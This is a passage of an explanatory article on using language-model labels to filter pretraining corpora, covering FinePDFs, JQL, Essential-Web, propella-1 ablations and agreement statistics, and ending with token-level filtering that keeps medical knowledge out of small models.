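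Hugging Face did not report how well each student model copied Qwen3, so part of the result could be due to one rubric being harder to learn. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The team suspects that the revised rubric did poorly because none of the benchmarks required graduate-level knowledge, and a corpus of advanced research might help a model in ways they didn't measure.

The instruction rubric was useful for the smaller job of removing spam. Many English PDFs are stuffed with search terms and made to look like free copies of books. The team removed these by dropping documents that scored below 1, which took out 13.8%. It used the original education rubric to build a more strictly filtered version, FinePDFs-Edu, from the top 10% of documents in each language.

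### What a training ablation can detect

A training ablation tests the rubric, teacher, student and cut-off together by measuring the performance of a model trained on the filtered data, which is what the developer wants to improve. Hugging Face trained a model with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens from each version of the PDF corpus. To test the filters in FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data, using about 28 billion tokens per model. They gave the two models different random samples and starting weights, then averaged the scores. They chose eight benchmarks on which small models beat guessing, improve steadily during training and score about the same when retrained, and used at most 1,000 questions from each.

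Random variation limits what such a test can detect. At 40% accuracy, a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, though some of this cancels when both models answer the same questions. Scores also vary when a model is retrained on the same corpus. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora, three times each. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most benchmarks. A single comparison is therefore enough to show that an 11-point gain on ARC is real, but a half-point gain on one benchmark could easily be due to chance.

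FinePDFs reduced the noise by recording the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This measure can improve while the model is still choosing the wrong option. To check that it reflected useful ability, the team also had models answer in their own words and used a language model to grade the answers. The two measures agreed on which of two corpora was better in 87% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark.

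An ablation can't detect a property that its benchmarks don't test. When Hugging Face compared ways of handling tables in PDFs, models trained on a corpus with no tables did best. The team still kept the tables and repaired the broken ones, because only two of its tasks required a model to understand tables. That decision was reasonable, but it depended on someone noticing what the benchmarks left out.

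The short runs also don't measure the harm from discarding text. A run on 36 billion tokens uses a small part of either corpus. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take more than eleven passes through FineWeb-Edu, and a short run cannot show how that repetition would affect the model. Penedo and colleagues met the same problem when they tested deduplication. They simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times, and a sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats.

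The ablations for the FineWeb datasets used more than 70 models and about 80,000 H100 hours, or about 1,100 hours per model. That total is thirteen times the compute used to score the whole corpus.

### Smaller and cheaper tests

Developers want to run ablations on the smallest models that would lead to the same choice of corpus as large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and used about 820,000 H100 hours. For each of the 300 pairs among the 25 corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave better results with small models also did so at 1 billion parameters.

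Decisions based on models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the computation. Fitting a curve through several model sizes and extending it, a common and more elaborate method, gave no better decisions for the same amount of computation.

Results from tiny models were enough to predict the winner on ARC Easy, but HellaSwag required much larger models. The winner on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, remained close to unpredictable. Measuring the probability a model assigned to the right answer helped with several benchmarks, including two programming tests that small models could not pass, but it did not help predict accuracy in mathematics.

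The 80% probably overstates how well the method works for tuning a filter, because some of the 25 corpora differ widely and are easier to rank than two versions of one filter with slightly different cut-offs. The study's largest models have 1 billion parameters and are trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes more computation than one FinePDFs run. The study therefore supports using very small models to predict the result of an ordinary ablation, but it does not show whether that ablation predicts the results of a model hundreds of times larger.

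The ranking of two corpora can also change during training. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ultra-FineWeb* that FineWeb-Edu beats FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens but trails it after 380 billion.

They propose a test that takes less compute because it starts from a model that is already nearly trained. They trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, then continued for 10 billion more, drawing 30% of the text from the corpus under test and the rest from the usual mixture. One test takes about 110 H100 hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens. At the from-scratch rate, the shared starting model would take about 13,000 hours, so a developer without one would need to run about twelve tests to save as much compute as training it used. A FinePDFs run would take some 550 hours at the same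 rate, about ninety times as much compute as Qwen3's labels for one rubric.

The table shows the change in accuracy when FineWeb-Edu replaces FineWeb under each kind of test.

| Benchmark | From scratch, 100 billion tokens | Short continued training |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | +10.8 | +1.4 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | +9.4 | +0.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +3.0 | +2.6 |
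| MMLU (exams) | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| SIQA (social situations) | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| PIQA (handling physical objects) | −1.2 | −1.6 |

The short test got the direction right on all eight benchmarks, but the large gains on ARC shrank to about the size of the noise. The comparison included only one pair of corpora, so it is hard to say how often the test would pick the wrong corpus. It seems good enough for discarding bad candidates before a full ablation.

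### Human scores and 35 languages

FineWeb-Edu and FinePDFs both compared their annotator models with other models. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the JQL filtering method, compared its annotator models with people. Fifteen people scored 511 English pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, three to a page. Some annotators in a pilot had misunderstood the task despite the written rubric, so the main study began with a training session. Even then, the highest and lowest scores for 14% of the pages differed by at least three points on a scale of 0 to 5, so some pages have no firm right answer for a model to match.

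Ali and colleagues used software to translate the pages into 35 European languages and asked a range of language models to score them. They compared the models by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the pages in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Gemma-3-27B's ranking was closest to the human one, but its exact scores matched the human scores relatively poorly, so a test based on mean squared error might have rejected it. The smallest candidate, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, did far worse than all the others, so a model without special training seems to need a certain minimum size for this task.

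The three best teachers were Gemma, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, students trained on their labels agreed with the human ranking slightly better than the teachers did. Ali and colleagues attribute this partly to the students' finer scale, since a student can give a page 2.6 where the teacher had to choose a whole number. The students score 11,000 documents a minute on one A100, an older Nvidia processor, so a billion documents would take about 1,500 hours.

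Each student reproduced its teacher's scoring tendencies. Gemma's student gave higher scores than Mistral's, and Mistral's gave higher scores than Llama's, but their rankings of documents were similar, with correlations above 0.87. A fixed cut-off of 3 would therefore keep very different amounts of text depending on the teacher. JQL instead sets a percentile threshold for each student's scores and keeps a document if it is above the threshold for all three.

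Ali and colleagues compared JQL with the fixed rules of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, in ablations on 13 languages that trained 2-billion-parameter models on up to 27 billion tokens. With a cut-off at the 60th percentile, JQL kept 4.8% more tokens than FineWeb2's rules, and the final benchmark results were 4.6% better. At the 70th percentile, it kept 15.8% fewer tokens and the results were 7.2% better. The students also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were not in their training data.

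These results show that model scores beat fixed rules in many languages. They cannot show how much the human scores contributed, because Ali and colleagues trained no downstream model on text chosen by a teacher model that people had not checked. The sampled pages were spread nearly evenly across scores from 0 to 4, which makes them easier to rank than ordinary web text, where most pages score low. The human scorers used the FineWeb-Edu rubric, so their scores test whether a model applies the rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric describes the right pages.

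### Better text or better test scores

Critics doubt that higher benchmark scores show that a filter has selected better text. This doubt predates labelling by language models. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Gao that aggressive filtering made models worse on a wide range of tasks, because the kind of text the filter favoured was a poor proxy for quality.

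The FinePDFs results give the critics some support. A rubric for school material did best, ahead of one for expert material, on tests that lean towards school knowledge. If developers choose a rubric by its benchmark results, a good result on the same benchmarks is weak evidence that the text it selects is better in general.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They studied a related filter that uses no teacher scores. A developer picks a small trusted collection, trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text, and keeps the pages the classifier rates as most similar to the collection. In 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC Easy.

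For two of the trusted collections, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the collection than no filtering did. If the filter worked by finding text like the trusted collection, the models should have become better at this too.

The reason lies in what the classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier ranks a page by the ratio

how common such pages are in the trusted collection / how common they are on the web

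Suppose explanatory articles make up 30% of the collection and 15% of the web, a ratio of 2, while worked exam answers make up 5% of the collection and 0.1% of the web, a ratio of 50. A strict filter selects the exam answers first, even though explanatory articles are six times as common in the collection. It favours the text in the collection that is least like ordinary web text, and in these experiments that text was also the closest to the benchmarks.

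Nait Saada and colleagues also applied a stricter test of whether the score ranks text by quality. They argue that training on cleaner text should make a model better even at predicting dirtier text, because the model learns more easily from clean text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's ranking. They conclude that such a filter mainly brings a model closer to its benchmarks.

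The same experiments also support filtering. The benchmark gains were real, and training on filtered web text could beat training on the trusted text itself. Nait Saada and colleagues used a small collection to build a reference set large enough to train on. A model trained on this set scored 50.1% on their benchmark, while one trained on web text that they had filtered using the set as a guide scored 53.8%. They recommend using filters to remove bad text at scale and advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset.

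Their results apply to FineWeb-Edu only by analogy, since its student learned from a rubric. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested that student directly. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and between 6% and 7% of the pages crossed the cut-off of 3. That is a large addition, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

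Some of this increase follows from the rubric, because a disorganised page cannot earn the third point and a rewrite that puts the same information in order may deserve it. But human scores suggest that the teacher, a Llama model, was also too generous. Human annotators using the same rubric scored 100 pages 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew those pages from the ones where rewriting had changed the student's score most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

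The losses on everyday reasoning are small and could be noise in a single comparison, but they recur. When Wang and colleagues compared another large web corpus, DCLM, before and after educational filtering, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points on HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and a test of general common sense, and rose by 6 to 7 points on ARC.

A broader filter can avoid part of this loss. Wang and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on several kinds of good text, including textbooks, answers to questions and pages that a language model had scored highly. On FineWeb, it matched or beat the educational filter on every benchmark, and the HellaSwag score was only 0.15 points lower than with no filtering. On DCLM, scores on four of the everyday benchmarks still fell by about a point.

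Mixing corpora is another remedy, because each corpus's filter keeps some text that the others reject. The best corpus in Hugging Face's PDF experiments combined FinePDFs-Edu with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, whose filter selects instructions and answers. Developers can also label many properties of each page at once and decide later which to select for.

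## Essential-Web and propella-1: small models that label billions of documents

A developer who filters with a single quality score has to define "quality" before labelling the corpus, and relabel it for a different purpose. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) instead labels each of 23.6 billion English web pages in twelve fields, so a developer can use a short database query to select, for example, chemistry tutorials that contain some reasoning. The corpus, from the company Essential AI, holds 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl.

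Three fields give the page's subject in increasing detail, with codes like those on library shelves (5 for science, 51 for mathematics, 512 for algebra). Two give the type of page, such as a news article or a tutorial, each from its own list. Two come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, and record the kinds of knowledge and thinking the page involves. Three grade the page's depth of reasoning, technical correctness and the education a reader needs. The remaining two flag damage from converting web pages to plain text. "Extraction artifacts" covers leftovers such as menus and broken formulas, and "missing content" covers gaps such as a text that stops mid-sentence. The annotator gives one label per field and may add a second, since a page can be both a tutorial and a list of common questions.

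The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled 104.6 million pages. A student with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on a sample of them and then labelled the whole corpus in about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 AMD MI300X processors. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed for FineWeb-Edu, this would cost $225,000, or about a cent per thousand pages. Labelling took about nine times as many GPU-hours per token as scoring FineWeb, but it produced twelve labels and the student read much more of each page. The student read pages in full unless they exceeded 30,000 characters, in which case it read the beginning, the end and a random passage from the middle.

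### Where the fiftyfold speed-up came from

The student labels pages fifty times as fast as its teacher, and most of the gain comes from writing less.

| Model | Instructions | Average output | Pages per second per GPU | Speed relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (teacher) | Full | 791 tokens | 1.4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Full | 791 tokens | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Full | 51 tokens | 50.9 | 36 |
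| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | None | 51 tokens | 70.3 | 50 |

A language model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, so a student model one sixty-fourth the size of its teacher was only 3.6 times as fast while it still wrote long answers. Hojel and colleagues made the student ten times faster again by training it to write only the label codes, which a program had extracted from the teacher's answers. Training it without the 2,104 tokens of instructions increased its speed by a further factor of 1.4. This gain was small because the server already processed the instructions once and reused the result for every page.

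The speed gained from each of the three changes depends on the others. Removing the instructions but keeping the long answers made the small model only 8% faster, while the 32B model without the instructions and with short answers would run at 4.5 times its original speed. A version of the student that picks labels directly, without writing any text, would be 2.7 times faster still, but Hojel and colleagues left that for future work.

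### Choosing the teacher

To choose a teacher, Hojel and colleagues compared four open models with two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages and 871 STEM pages. They used a lenient form of kappa that counts two annotators as agreeing on a field if they share at least one label. The table gives the average kappa over the twelve fields.

| Model | Kappa, random pages | Kappa, STEM pages | Pages per second per GPU |
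|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.52 | 0.53 | not reported |

DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, agreed most closely with the commercial models, but it labelled only 0.14 pages a second with the software available when the labelling began. At that speed, one pass over 104.6 million pages would have taken about 208,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the student model needed for the entire corpus. Qwen2.5-32B could label the same pages in about 21,000 GPU-hours, and it was faster than the larger Qwen model and agreed more closely with the commercial models.

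A later experiment suggests that using the better teacher, DeepSeek-V3, would have been practical. The student's labels matched those of the commercial models as closely after 12 billion tokens of training as after 82 billion. Twelve billion tokens is roughly 12 million pages, which DeepSeek-V3 could have labelled in about 24,000 GPU-hours even with the slow software. Nobody has tested whether training on DeepSeek-V3's labels would have produced a better student.

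The choice of model also depends on which fields matter. The 14B model had by far the lowest average score, but it matched the 32B model on broad subject, with a kappa of 0.88 on random pages. On the kind of knowledge a page involves, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.62 for the 32B model. A developer who only wanted to sort pages by broad subject could have used the 14B model.

### Agreement field by field

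The student's average kappa on random pages is 0.71, just below the teacher's 0.74. The individual fields moved much more than that.

| Field | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Page type (second list) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Detailed subject | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Educational level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
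| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 |

In an appendix, Hojel and colleagues attribute part of these swings to kappa itself. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so when chance agreement is high, a small change in raw agreement changes kappa a lot. On extraction artifacts, raw agreement fell by 14 points, from 93% to 79%, while kappa fell by 47. On educational level, raw agreement rose from 96% to 98%, but kappa fell because chance agreement rose from 72% to 91%. They attribute high chance agreement to labels that apply to most pages and to the lenient matching rule, which makes agreement easy.

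This explains the size of the fall on extraction artifacts, but the student really is worse there. Its disagreements with the commercial models trebled, from 7% of pages to 21%, and it agrees with them only eight percentage points more often than would be expected by chance. More of the same training didn't help. Its kappa was 0.28 after 12 billion tokens and 0.27 after 82 billion.

The shortcuts that made the final student fast may partly explain why it is weakest on extraction artifacts and missing content. In a trial on eight of the fields, Hojel and colleagues compared a student that kept the instructions and long answers with a faster one that had neither. The fast version did worse only on those two fields. On extraction artifacts, it scored 0.20 on random pages and 0.21 on STEM pages, while the slow version scored 0.31 and 0.48. The fast version did better on subject and on the Bloom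 fields, so the averages came out almost equal, and Hojel and colleagues concluded that the shortcuts did little or no harm. The trial is only suggestive, because each version was run once and the fast one had seen more pages by the point of comparison.

The gains on reasoning depth and technical correctness also appear in raw agreement, and may come from the student averaging out the teacher's random errors. But chance agreement on reasoning depth also rose, from 69% to 89%, which would happen if the student gave a second label more often or kept to the most common labels. Kappa subtracts chance agreement, but it still counts a match on either label. The accuracy of the first label alone is unknown, and most of the filters that Hojel and colleagues built use only that label.

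They devised a stricter kappa that gives partial credit for partial overlap, and it reduced the swings. They left out its scores because it changed no decision after averaging over the fields. Those scores would have been more useful than the average to someone who filters on a single field.

### Domain recall

Hojel and colleagues also used a check that doesn't need a model as a reference. They hand-picked websites that are at least 90% about one subject, such as MathOverflow for mathematics and Stack Overflow for programming, and counted every page from those sites as belonging to that subject. Domain recall is the share of these pages that a filter selects.

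A filter that keeps everything has 100% recall, so recall is only useful alongside the share of the whole corpus that the filter keeps. For comparison, Hojel and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier for each subject.

| Subject and filter | Domain recall | Share of corpus kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, student's subject label | 97.6% | 0.52% |
| Mathematics, word-based classifier, strict | 74.6% | 3.8% |
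| Mathematics, word-based classifier, loose | 98.5% | 47.9% |
| Programming, student's subject label | 97.1% | 7.6% |
| Programming, student's subject and page type | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Programming, word-based classifier | 25.2% | 6.4% |

The student's results are within about a point of the teacher's, although they come from a fresh sample of 102.6 million pages. Hojel and colleagues acknowledge that the word-based classifiers are weak baselines. The programming classifier was trained on software package documentation, while many of the vetted sites are discussion forums.

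Recall is probably higher on vetted sites than elsewhere, because a page on MathOverflow is easier to recognise as mathematics than a derivation in an economist's blog. The check also provides little evidence about precision, because only about 12,500 of the roughly 530,000 pages the student selected (2%) come from the vetted mathematics sites. The other 98% could include many mistakes without changing the result, although the student kept too small a share of pages to have let in as many false positives as the loose word-based classifier did.

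### Training on the selected pages

Hojel and colleagues then tested the labels in training. They took models with 2.3 billion parameters, already trained on 320 billion tokens, and trained them on another 80 billion from each corpus. DCLM was the general corpus for comparison. Some of the new corpora used the labels alone, and others combined them with an existing classifier, usually DCLM's own quality score. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tests for each subject.

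| Subject | DCLM | Specialised corpus | Labels alone | Labels and existing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tests) | 12.1 | 23.5 (FineMath) | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Code (3 tests) | 35.2 | 33.2 (OpenCoder) | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| Medicine (5 tests) | 37.2 | 35.5 (TheBlueScrubs) | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| STEM (1 test) | 27.7 | none | 29.1 | 34.5 |

Training on pages selected by label gave lower mathematics scores than training on FineMath, a corpus built with a pipeline designed for mathematics. Most of the gap came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the score was 21.3% with the labelled pages and 26.4% with FineMath. Filtering the pages labelled as mathematics with FineMath's own classifier raised the score to only 22.4%. One likely reason is that the FineMath pipeline converts web pages with software that preserves formulas, while labelling cannot restore formulas that general-purpose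 software has already garbled. The subject filter may also have been too narrow. When Hojel and colleagues labelled FineMath's pages, only 62% counted as mathematics, and many of the rest were physics or economics.

The gain in code comes almost entirely from one test of computing knowledge, where the score rose from 32% to 47%. On the two tests that require writing programs, scores were about the same for all the corpora.

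In code and medicine, the labels alone did no better than DCLM. The large gains came from combining them with DCLM's quality score. The medical and STEM results show this most clearly, because the combined corpus there is the labelled selection with low-scoring pages removed. Selecting pages by subject and selecting them by general quality seem to help in different ways, so the twelve fields look more like a supplement to a single quality score than a replacement for it.

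These experiments don't measure how much the student's errors worsen the results, because they include no comparison with a corpus selected using the teacher's labels. The filters use only subject, page type, reasoning depth and technical correctness, so a student that labelled extraction artifacts at random would have produced the same corpora.

In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested more of the fields one at a time, using a private web corpus that a single quality score had already sorted into 200 levels. They trained small models on pages that shared one label and measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to test questions. Pages flagged as truncated made the models worse, and pages flagged for extraction artifacts also made them worse, but by less. Labels with low agreement can evidently still identify pages that make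 models worse, although Varshney and colleagues thought these two fields were noisy and halved their weight when training a faster classifier.

They also added a field for how quickly a page goes out of date. Their best filter kept pages that need at least a high-school education, contain at least intermediate reasoning and stay valid indefinitely. Only a tenth of the pages in the second-best tier, levels 191 to 199, passed. Models trained on that tenth had 13.7% lower loss on two programming tests than models trained on the unfiltered top level, but did slightly worse on the broad exam questions of MMLU. The single score had therefore ranked many useful pages too low, at least for programming and mathematics, and the separate labels helped find them.

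### propella-1: eighteen properties in 57 languages

Essential-Web covers only English. Idahl and colleagues, at the company ellamind, built propella-1 to label documents in 57 languages. It comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and returns eighteen properties:

- how complete the text is, how much of the page is real content, and how long that content is
- a one-sentence description
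- the type of content, the industry it concerns and the kind of technical knowledge it contains
- writing quality, density of information, educational value and depth of reasoning
- the intended audience, commercial bias and how soon the text will go out of date
- whether it is safe, and whether it contains personal information
- the regions and countries it concerns

Several leading language models labelled the training documents, following a rubric of about 8,000 words. The prompt with the full rubric was about 14,000 tokens long, while the student models trained on these labels need a prompt of only about 800 tokens. The providers' content filters sometimes blocked the labelling of problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand. This blocking matters especially for the safety property, because it removed examples of the documents that property is meant to flag.

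Idahl and colleagues compared the students with Gemini-3-Pro, a large commercial model from Google, on 3,000 documents. They left out the one-sentence description and combined the other seventeen properties into one score:

overall = (11 × mean weighted kappa + 5 × mean overlap + 1 × F1) / 17

Eleven properties are graded scales, such as educational value from none to high. Weighted kappa penalises a miss by the square of its distance, so a two-step miss counts four times as much as a one-step miss. Five properties allow several labels at once, and overlap is the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number that either chose. F1 applies to the yes-or-no question about personal information. The result combines these measures, so it can't be read as a percentage of correct labels or compared with Essential-Web's kappa.

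| Model | Overall score | Documents per second on one H100 | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.729 | 39.9 | 7.0 |
| 1.7B | 0.737 | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| 4B | 0.779 | 22.4 | 12.4 |

Lower-precision arithmetic raises the 4B model's speed to 27 documents per second, or 10.3 GPU-hours per million, with no loss in score. The 0.6B model would save only about a third of those GPU-hours, so the 4B model is the sensible choice for most purposes. Idahl and colleagues used the 4B model to label just over three billion documents, which would take about 31,000 GPU-hours at 10.3 per million. Essential-Web's student needed about 3.8 GPU-hours per million pages, but it ran on a different processor and its answers are only about a third as long.

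The 4B model agreed with Gemini-3-Pro more closely than Gemini-3-Flash did, even though Flash had the full rubric in its prompt. But an average over seventeen properties can hide a low score on one of them even more easily than an average over twelve. If one property's score fell from 0.74 to 0.27, as the score for extraction artifacts did in Essential-Web, the overall score would drop by less than 0.03, which is smaller than the gap between the 1.7B and 4B models.

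Idahl and colleagues trained no downstream model on text selected with these labels, which they call the most important gap in their work. Instead, they used the labels to describe existing corpora. For example, 21.4% of German documents in FinePDFs were labeled excellent, compared with 2.4% in FineWeb-2. A difference that large is probably real, but it shows only how the annotator rates the two corpora, not whether the "excellent" documents are better to train on. The revised education rubric in FinePDFs is a reminder that higher-rated documents are sometimes no better for training.

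### Reference labels made by other models

Both projects evaluate their student models by comparing their labels with those of other language models. If a student and its reference model make the same mistake, the mistake counts as agreement. For instance, both models might label a confident, well-organised page of false medical advice as technically correct.

Suppose the reference model gives the wrong yes-or-no label to a share e of the documents, and the student disagrees with it on a share d. The student's true error rate can then be anything from the difference between e and d to their sum. If the reference is wrong on 10% and the student disagrees on 5%, the student is wrong on between 5% and 15%, with 15% occurring when it repeats every reference mistake and adds its own. The agreement score measures only d, so it sets no useful limit on the true error rate without some outside check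 on e.

Hojel and colleagues defend their choice with a small human study. Six people labelled 1,150 pages for subject, page type, reasoning depth and educational level. They worked in two groups of three, with 575 pages per group. The table shows the range and average of kappa across pairs of annotators.

| Pair | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
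| A person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| A person and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | | | 0.81 |

Every one of the six agreed more with both models than with the other people in the group. This is what we would expect if the models were close to the right answer and the people made scattered mistakes. A rough calculation supports that reading. With a yes-or-no label that splits the pages evenly, and annotators whose errors are independent, kappa between two of them is

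(1 − 2r₁) × (1 − 2r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are their error rates. An average of 0.46 between people gives each person a factor of about 0.68. The average of 0.64 between people and models then gives each model a factor of about 0.94, so two models should agree at about 0.89. If they shared many mistakes that people don't make, they would agree more than that. In fact they agree less, at 0.81. The real fields have more than two options and allow second labels, so the figures are only indicative, but they show no sign of large errors that the models share and people avoid.

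The defence is reasonable for the four kinds of label it covers, though the average over the four could again hide a weak one. It doesn't cover technical correctness, the Bloom fields or the two extraction fields, and it doesn't test GPT-4o, which supplied half of the reference labels. It also can't detect mistakes that people and models share. These seem most likely in technical correctness, since a reader without the right training may be as easily impressed by a confident tone as a model is. Agreement of 0.46 between people suggests that the instructions were vague or the annotators had little practice, which makes the annotators a poor standard for the models to beat.

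Idahl and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They warn that their student models and Gemini-3-Pro may share biases, because leading language models also produced the training labels, and that language models tend to favour answers resembling their own. They also warn that the samples for individual languages may be too small to reveal uneven quality; spread evenly, 3,000 documents would give only about 53 per language. The objection therefore applies more strongly to propella-1. Its lead over Gemini-3-Flash shows that it has learned to apply the rubric as the largest models do, but those models may apply it incorrectly.

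The evidence for Essential-Web's labels is stronger because domain recall and the training experiments don't depend on another model's labels. These tests support its subject labels well and, less directly, its labels for page type and reasoning. Propella-1 has no such evidence yet, although some of its properties closely resemble fields that Varshney and colleagues found useful in training, including depth of reasoning and how soon a text goes out of date.

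## Removing a subject from pretraining data with imperfect labels

Developers can also use labels to keep a subject out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. They usually do this to stop the model from learning things that would help someone build a weapon. Developers can instead train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions or to unlearn the answers, but the model often keeps much of the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning (further training) on the subject brings it back. A model that never read about the subject has more to learn during fine-tuning.

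Removing a subject requires more accurate labels than filtering for quality. A few bad pages that get past a quality filter only dilute the corpus, which does little harm to large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large, well-trained models even benefit from text that developers usually consider poor. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filter kept the top 3% of a corpus at a small training budget and the top 30% at a budget a thousand times larger. But a model that can learn from scattered, noisy text can also learn an unwanted subject from the pages a filter misses.

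A model may not need much of the text that a filter misses to learn the subject. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus without the programming language Rust, then on the full corpus. The model closed half the gap to an unfiltered model after 9.4 million tokens, while training from scratch had taken 450 million to reach the same level. If a subject fills 1% of a trillion-token corpus, a filter with 99% recall leaves 100 million tokens of it. The comparison is rough, because those tokens would be spread throughout training.

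Mistakes in the other direction remove useful knowledge. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a corpus limited to what American children learn up to fifth grade. In a labelled check set, the filter let through none of the more advanced material but kept only about 35% of the suitable material. This loss was acceptable because the filtered corpus was still larger than the researchers needed.

### Labelling medical text token by token

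In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how labelling errors affect this kind of filter. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, and tried to keep medicine out of them while leaving biology in. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because models of this size learn too little about those for a filter's effect to show. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

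They labelled single tokens because an article about greenhouse farming, for example, may contain one sentence on food poisoning. They had no corpus with such labels, so they made one using Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as references to health.

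Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual. They then added any neighbouring token on which at least one feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. They did this to label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", rather than only the last word.

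They then trained a student on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. The student combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term can depend on the words on either side. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.894 on FineWeb-Edu text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters. The reference labels came from the autoencoder and contain systematic errors, so some of the student's apparent mistakes may be correct.

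Rathi and Radford also trained a document classifier on labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 score was higher, at 0.941, but it was a much weaker filter. It flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Since 37% of all documents were more than a tenth medical, at least 19% of all documents stayed in the corpus with that much medical text. Even a perfect document classifier would have this problem, and F1 does not measure it.

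### The effect on the trained models

Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens by replacing each one with a placeholder and leaving it out of the training signal. They then measured each model's loss on medical articles, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. From this they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it would need about a seven-thousandth of the computation the filtered model had used with token removal, and about a thirtieth with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

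The figure of 7,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. A factor of 7,000 exceeds that range, so it probably depends on extrapolating the curve below the smallest model.

The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. When Rathi and Radford varied how much text each method removed, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

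### Random flips

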